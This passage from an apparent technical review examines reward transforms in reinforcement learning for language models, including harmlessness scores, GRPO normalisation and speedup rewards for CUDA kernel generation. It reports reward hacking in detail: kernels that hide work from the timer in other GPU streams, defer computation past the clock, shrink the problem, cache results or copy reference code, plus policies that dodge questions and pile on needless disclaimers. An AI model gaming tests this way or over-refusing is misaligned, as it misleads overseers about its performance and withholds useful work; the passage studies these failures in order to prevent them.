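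Their transform has a threshold, a curvature and a slope for scores below the threshold. After a search over a small set of values, they chose

f(r) = ln(1 + r) if r > 0, and f(r) = 2r if r ≤ 0.

The transformation compresses positive scores logarithmically and doubles negative ones. Its slope drops from 2 just below zero to 1 just above it, then keeps falling as the score rises. The transformation applies only to a harmlessness score, and an untransformed helpfulness score is added to the result.

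They trained Gemma 2B on the combined reward with a version of REINFORCE, then used a larger Gemma model to compare the trained model's responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. They also removed each half of the transform in turn. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Transform of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above zero, double slope below | 61% | 52% |
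| Logarithm above zero, no change below | 57% | 27% |
| No change above zero, double slope below | 57% | 59% |

In the middle row, which comes closest to testing the logarithm alone, the policy became much less helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues traced this to responses that avoided the question. It is unclear why the policy did this, since compressing high harmlessness scores should have reduced its incentive to be cautious. The result may therefore reflect an unstable run more than a general property of logarithms. With the double slope already applied, adding the logarithm raised harmlessness by four points and lowered helpfulness by seven. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call these differences modest and conclude that the heavier penalty for bad scores plays the more central role.

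The full transform seemed to reduce some exploits. In the paper's examples, the policy trained on the plain sum ended its answers with smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and repeated disclaimers that it was not a doctor, even when the user had asked about hot dog toppings. The policy trained on the transformed reward mostly gave ordinary answers.

All of these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.2, but the policies weren't compared at equal KL divergence. Doubling the slope for bad scores weakens the KL penalty relative to those scores, while the logarithm strengthens it relative to good ones. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how far each policy moved from the reference model. The threshold of zero also has no fixed meaning for a score learned from preferences, so the same formula could behave differently with another reward model.

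### Using the reward model's uncertainty

Every transform in these experiments gives equal rewards to equal leads, whether or not the reward model has good grounds for them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider not only a response's score but also how much the reward model would have to change for the response to cross its group's average. Crossing the average in either direction would switch training between making the response more likely and making it less likely.

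Most reward models compute a score from a list of internal features, using a final layer of weights. For changes to that layer, the smallest change that reverses a response's advantage A is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's list of features and h̄ is the group's average. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses both lead their group by two points, but one has features at a distance of 1 from the average and the other at a distance of 10. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps 95% of its advantage and the second keeps 50%. No function of the score alone could treat them differently.

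Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and instruction-following, with a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. On summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against human-written summaries was 60% with SignCert-PO and 21% with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, both had win rates of about 66%, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78%. SignCert-PO's gains were largest when the reward model had been trained on few comparisons.

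SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 on the Pythia model, true quality collapsed with and without the method. A reward model can also be confidently wrong, in which case SignCert-PO would leave most of the weight on an exploit whose advantage is hard to reverse.

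## Rewards with a natural zero: training models to speed up code

A program's speedup suits a logarithm better than a reward-model score does, because a speedup of 1 always means no improvement. The speedups from separate optimisations also tend to multiply, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *CUDA-L1*. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the two together make it six times as fast. With a logarithmic reward, each change adds a fixed amount, whether it is made first or second.

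When timing errors grow in proportion to the speedup, the logarithm also makes them about the same size at every speedup. It does the same for the similar noise in neurons' responses to strong stimuli, so the comparison with sensation fits these timing errors better than it fits a reward model's errors.

### How a speedup becomes a reward

Much of this research is on training language models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model reads a PyTorch program and writes a CUDA replacement. An automatic system then compiles the replacement, compares its outputs with the original's on random inputs, and times both. The speedup is the original's running time divided by the replacement's.

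In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave a correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one zero. They trained QwQ-32B using GRPO and let it revise each kernel after seeing the results. On 100 test tasks, with 16 attempts per task of eight rounds each, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speedup of the best kernel rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting failures as zero.

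Raw speedups vary widely between tasks, even when the measurements are right. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The CUDA-L1 model replaced the full multiplication with a simple scaling of each row, which made the program 64 times as fast. Across all 250 tasks, CUDA-L1's average speedup was 3.12, but the median was 1.42 and the highest was 120. The program with the highest speedup contributes 0.48 of the 3.12.

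Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUDA Agent* that raw speedup gives too much weight to outliers and easy tasks. A 10% improvement to a program that experts have already tuned may take more skill than a 64-fold improvement to an inefficient one.

The share of time saved is a reasonable alternative to the logarithm, and it may be what a developer who pays for GPU time cares about. It equals 1 − 1/S for a speedup of S. Speedups of 2, 4 and 100 save 50%, 75% and 99% of the time, so going from 4 to 100 is worth less than going from 1 to 2. This scale has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, and a program that takes ten times as long as the original scores −9.

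### Clipping, a logarithm and milestones

CUDA-L1 subtracts the mean of the rewards, divides by their standard deviation and clips the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. Li and colleagues wanted to stop the model from concentrating on any single high-scoring solution, "whether legitimate or not". They justify the limit of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant achievement. But the formula applies the limit after rescaling, so the upper limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which could be a speedup of 2 or of 50.

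Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) use a logarithmic reward for CUDAPERF in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*. A correct program receives log₂ S, where S is its speedup, limited to between −0.5 and 4. The reward is therefore constant for speedups above 16 or below about 0.71. Mahmud et al. chose this scale to keep training stable and to prevent extreme speedups from dominating the reward.

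Even a reward with a natural zero can rank programs badly when a designer adds other terms. CUDAPERF deducts twice the share of tests that a program fails, so a program that fails one test in five gets −0.4. A correct program that runs at 0.7 times the original speed gets a lower reward, −0.5. CUDAPERF also adds a score from a small network trained to recognise features of fast code, which could reverse this order or widen the gap. The base of the logarithm also matters because it sets how much speed counts relative to the other terms.

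CUDA Agent replaces the continuous speedup with four possible rewards:

- −1 if the program is incorrect
- 1 if it is correct but doesn't qualify for a higher reward
- 2 if it takes at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, which runs operations one by one
- 3 if it also takes at least 5% less time than the output of torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser.

Speed beyond the last milestone adds no reward, so a program 1.06 times as fast as both baselines gets the same reward as one 100 times as fast.

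Dai and colleagues compared these milestones with a raw reward that equals the speedup over torch.compile for correct programs and −1 for incorrect ones. They trained Seed1.6, a 230-billion-parameter model, and evaluated it on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The speedups below are geometric means over correct programs.

| Training reward | Correct | Faster than ordinary PyTorch | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile |
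|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25× |

The milestone reward produced faster programs even though it gave no extra reward for speedups beyond about 5%. Dai and colleagues think clear targets gave the model a more reliable signal than noisy ratios of running times. The training algorithm may also have contributed. CUDA Agent uses PPO, whose value network has to predict rewards across many tasks, and predicting a number between −1 and 3 is easier than predicting a speedup that could be 1 or 100. The value network's predictions mattered, because the share of programs that beat torch.compile fell to 50.9% when Dai and colleagues skipped the network's preliminary training.

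This is good evidence against rewarding raw speedup in that system, but it doesn't show what a logarithm would do. The milestones also change the penalty for incorrect programs relative to slow ones and add a second baseline. Mahmud and colleagues report speedups up to 3.32 times those of CUDA Agent, but CUDAPERF differs in its base model, training data and use of code features, so the difference can't be attributed to the logarithm.

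### One outlier in a normalised group

CUDAPERF, CUDA-L1 and Kevin use GRPO, whose normalisation alters the effect of these rewards. Suppose four correct programs have speedups of 1, 2, 4 and 100. The table shows each program's advantage under different rewards and, in the last column, the gap between the programs with speedups of 2 and 4. The milestone row assumes equal speedups over both baselines and applies GRPO's formula for comparison, although CUDA Agent used PPO.

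| Reward | 1× | 2× | 4× | 100× | Gap between 2× and 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | −0.61 | −0.59 | −0.54 | 1.73 | 0.05 |
| log₂ of speedup | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.16 | 1.66 | 0.39 |
| log₂, capped at 4 | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| Share of time saved | −1.53 | −0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Milestones | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

With raw speedups, GRPO discourages the 4× program almost as strongly as the one with no improvement. Taking the logarithm makes the gap in advantage between the 2× and 4× programs about eight times as large, but lowers the outlier's advantage only from 1.73 to 1.66. The 4× program's advantage stays negative until CUDAPERF's cap reduces the outlier to 16×.

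GRPO's limit on a single extreme score, which was √7 for a group of eight, follows from a general rule. After normalisation, the G advantages in a group add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one advantage is z, the others must add up to −z, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, at −z/(G − 1). The squares therefore satisfy

z² + z²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which simplifies to z ≤ √(G − 1).

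The ceiling is 1.73 for a group of four and 3.87 for a group of 16, even if the outlier's speedup is a million. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which lowers the ceiling slightly.) As the outlier grows, the other advantages approach −1/√(G − 1), so the group is scored almost as if the outlier had passed and all the other samples had failed.

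The logarithm delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. If the outlier's speedup rises from 100× to 10,000×, its advantage after the logarithm rises to 1.72, and the gap between the advantages of the 2× and 4× programs shrinks to 0.19. Under GRPO, the logarithm therefore helps mainly by restoring distinctions among ordinary programs. The outlier still gets the largest reward, which is right only if its speedup is real.

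GRPO can also undo a cap that a designer applies before normalisation. Suppose CUDA-L1's mean and standard deviation came from the same four programs. Clipping would reduce the outlier's value from 1.73 to 1.5, but GRPO's normalisation would raise it back to 1.73, and the gap between the 2× and 4× programs would still be only 0.05. Clipping works better if the mean and standard deviation come from a wider set of rewards. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, for example, clipping would cap speedups at 8×, and the gap would grow to 0.75.

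### Fake speedups and better checks

A speedup has a natural zero only if the measurement is accurate. Dai and colleagues cite a report that a kernel from an earlier system, advertised as 150 times faster, ran three times slower. In base-2 logarithms, its reward would be 7.2 instead of −1.6. The logarithm makes the error smaller, but the slowdown still receives a high reward.

The most common exploit in CUDA-L1's early training was running work where the timer didn't measure it. A GPU can run work in several parallel queues, called streams. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so the model learned to move work to others. Li and colleagues found this in 82 of 250 generated programs, and it produced an entirely artificial 18-fold overall speedup. They fixed it by making the timer wait for every stream to finish.

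Other programs returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the clock had stopped. GitHub users discovered this, and Li and colleagues responded by checking that the output was an ordinary block of numbers already stored in memory. The model also reduced the size of the problem it was supposed to solve, and saved earlier results and reused them when a new input had the same memory address.

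Li and colleagues also added general precautions. Another model inspects any program whose reward jumps sharply, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. If a speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous record, they measure it again on a second GPU and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%. These checks test whether a large speedup is real, whereas taking the logarithm only reduces the reward for it.

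Some exploits don't produce large speedups. In Baronio and colleagues' early experiments, a model with seven billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference code, or wrapped it in a fallback that ran when its own kernel failed. Copied code runs at about the original speed, so it earned only about 1.3 points. But if the other 15 programs in a group failed and earned zero, the copy would get the maximum advantage of 3.87. Taking log(1 + r) would not change that advantage, because the group's rewards would still take only two values.

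Baronio and colleagues switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, which wrote correct kernels more often. The model still found a subtler shortcut, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the time-consuming ones in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. CUDA Agent blocks similar fallbacks while the program runs and uses file permissions to stop the model from editing the test and timing scripts.

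### The case for giving rare successes more weight

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that training often gives extreme rewards too little weight, which is the opposite of the problem compression is meant to fix. Two policies can have the same average reward even though only one sometimes produces an excellent answer, and that one is more useful to someone who can draw many samples and keep the best. If training makes excellent answers too rare to appear in its samples, the model can no longer learn from them.

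Their method, TailRL, uses a logarithm in a different place. Let p(τ) be the policy's chance of getting a reward above τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under this curve, and TailRL replaces p with its logarithm:

- ordinary objective: ∫ p(τ) dτ
- TailRL: ∫ log p(τ) dτ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With pass–fail rewards, TailRL's objective is log p, which a form of rejection sampling also approximately maximises. Log p gives extra weight to rare successes, and TailRL extends this weighting to every reward level, so doubling the chance of exceeding some level from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%.

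TailRL divides each portion of reward equally among the sampled programs that reach it. For speedups of 1, 2, 4 and 100, all four programs share the first point, three share the second, and two share the points between 2 and 4. The fastest program gets the remaining 96. Their weights are therefore 0.25, 0.58, 1.58 and 97.58, and the algorithm subtracts the mean weight from each to get the advantages.

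With TailRL, the 100× program's lead over the 4× program is 96 times the gap between the 4× and 2× programs, compared with 48 times for raw speedups and 4.6 times for logarithms. TailRL therefore shifts the weights in the opposite direction from compression.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on slow C++ programs from programming competitions. The reward was the rewritten program's speedup if it passed every test and zero if it didn't, so copying the original reliably gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

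GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their answers were correct, but their average reward settled just below 1. TailRL made more mistakes, but its average reward reached 2.92. On 878 test problems, TailRL's best answer out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO. Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran each method three times. TailRL was still improving when training stopped.

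Compressing the rewards could make copying even more attractive. Suppose a rewrite has a 30% chance of working and being five times as fast as the original, and otherwise gets a reward of 0. Its average raw reward is 1.5, better than the 1 for copying. With log(1 + r), using natural logarithms, the average is 0.54 for rewriting and 0.69 for copying, so the logarithm's risk aversion would lead training to favour copying over useful experiments.

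A second test suggests that TailRL helps most when the starting policy rarely succeeds. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze, starting from policies that succeeded between about 0.01% and 1% of the time. The methods performed similarly when the starting policy was relatively good. At the lowest success rates, TailRL succeeded but GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably.

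TailRL depends on its highest rewards being genuine. The C++ experiment timed programs on a simulated processor, where a program's running time didn't vary between runs, so no program could appear faster by luck. But if a timing loophole like the one in KernelBench had existed, TailRL would have given an exceptionally large weight to the first program that exploited it.

The logarithm can also be combined with TailRL. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some reward levels more weight than others in TailRL is equivalent to transforming the rewards first. A designer could therefore apply TailRL to log₂ S, so that the logarithm sets the value of each speedup and TailRL adds weight to rare ones. In the example, the outlier's lead would then be 9.3 times the gap between the 2× and 4× programs.

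### When dividing by the group's spread does harm

GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the effect of outliers, but it also magnifies tiny differences. Suppose four programs have measured speedups of 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 that differ only because of timing noise. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, about as large as in a group with real improvements. Taking the logarithm of the speedups changes almost nothing because the logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short range. CUDA Agent's milestones would give all four programs the same reward, since none is 5% faster.

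Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the same problem for reward models. They treat each reward as true quality plus noise, so the variance of a group's rewards is roughly the sum of the two variances. When the responses are almost equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the spread turns that noise into full-sized updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a reward model with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass–fail rewards.

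The division can also magnify a small bonus that a designer meant to be harmless. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points, and predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 over a whole episode. When every attempt in a group failed, these predictions could account for most of the remaining differences between rewards. If λ is the size of the bonus and s is an attempt's prediction score, the advantage is then approximately

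λ(s − mean of s)/(λ · standard deviation of s),

and λ cancels. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and in every case the agents ended up succeeding in 1% of tasks or fewer. The agents with the original coefficient learned to predict almost perfectly while no longer completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

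Something similar may happen with partial credit for code. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding incorrect kernels that compiled or ran, and the model began to produce kernels that only compiled. In a group with no correct kernel, GRPO would give such a kernel a large advantage however small the bonus was.

Without the division, however, advantages are no longer limited to √(G − 1). In the group with speedups of 1, 2, 4 and 100, the outlier's advantage becomes 73, while the largest advantage in the group whose speedups differ only by noise is 0.015. One task could dominate a batch of updates. Taking base-2 logarithms first reduces the outlier's advantage to 4.2, and CUDAPERF's cap reduces it to 2.25. The logarithm therefore limits outliers much more in algorithms that only subtract the group's mean than in GRPO.
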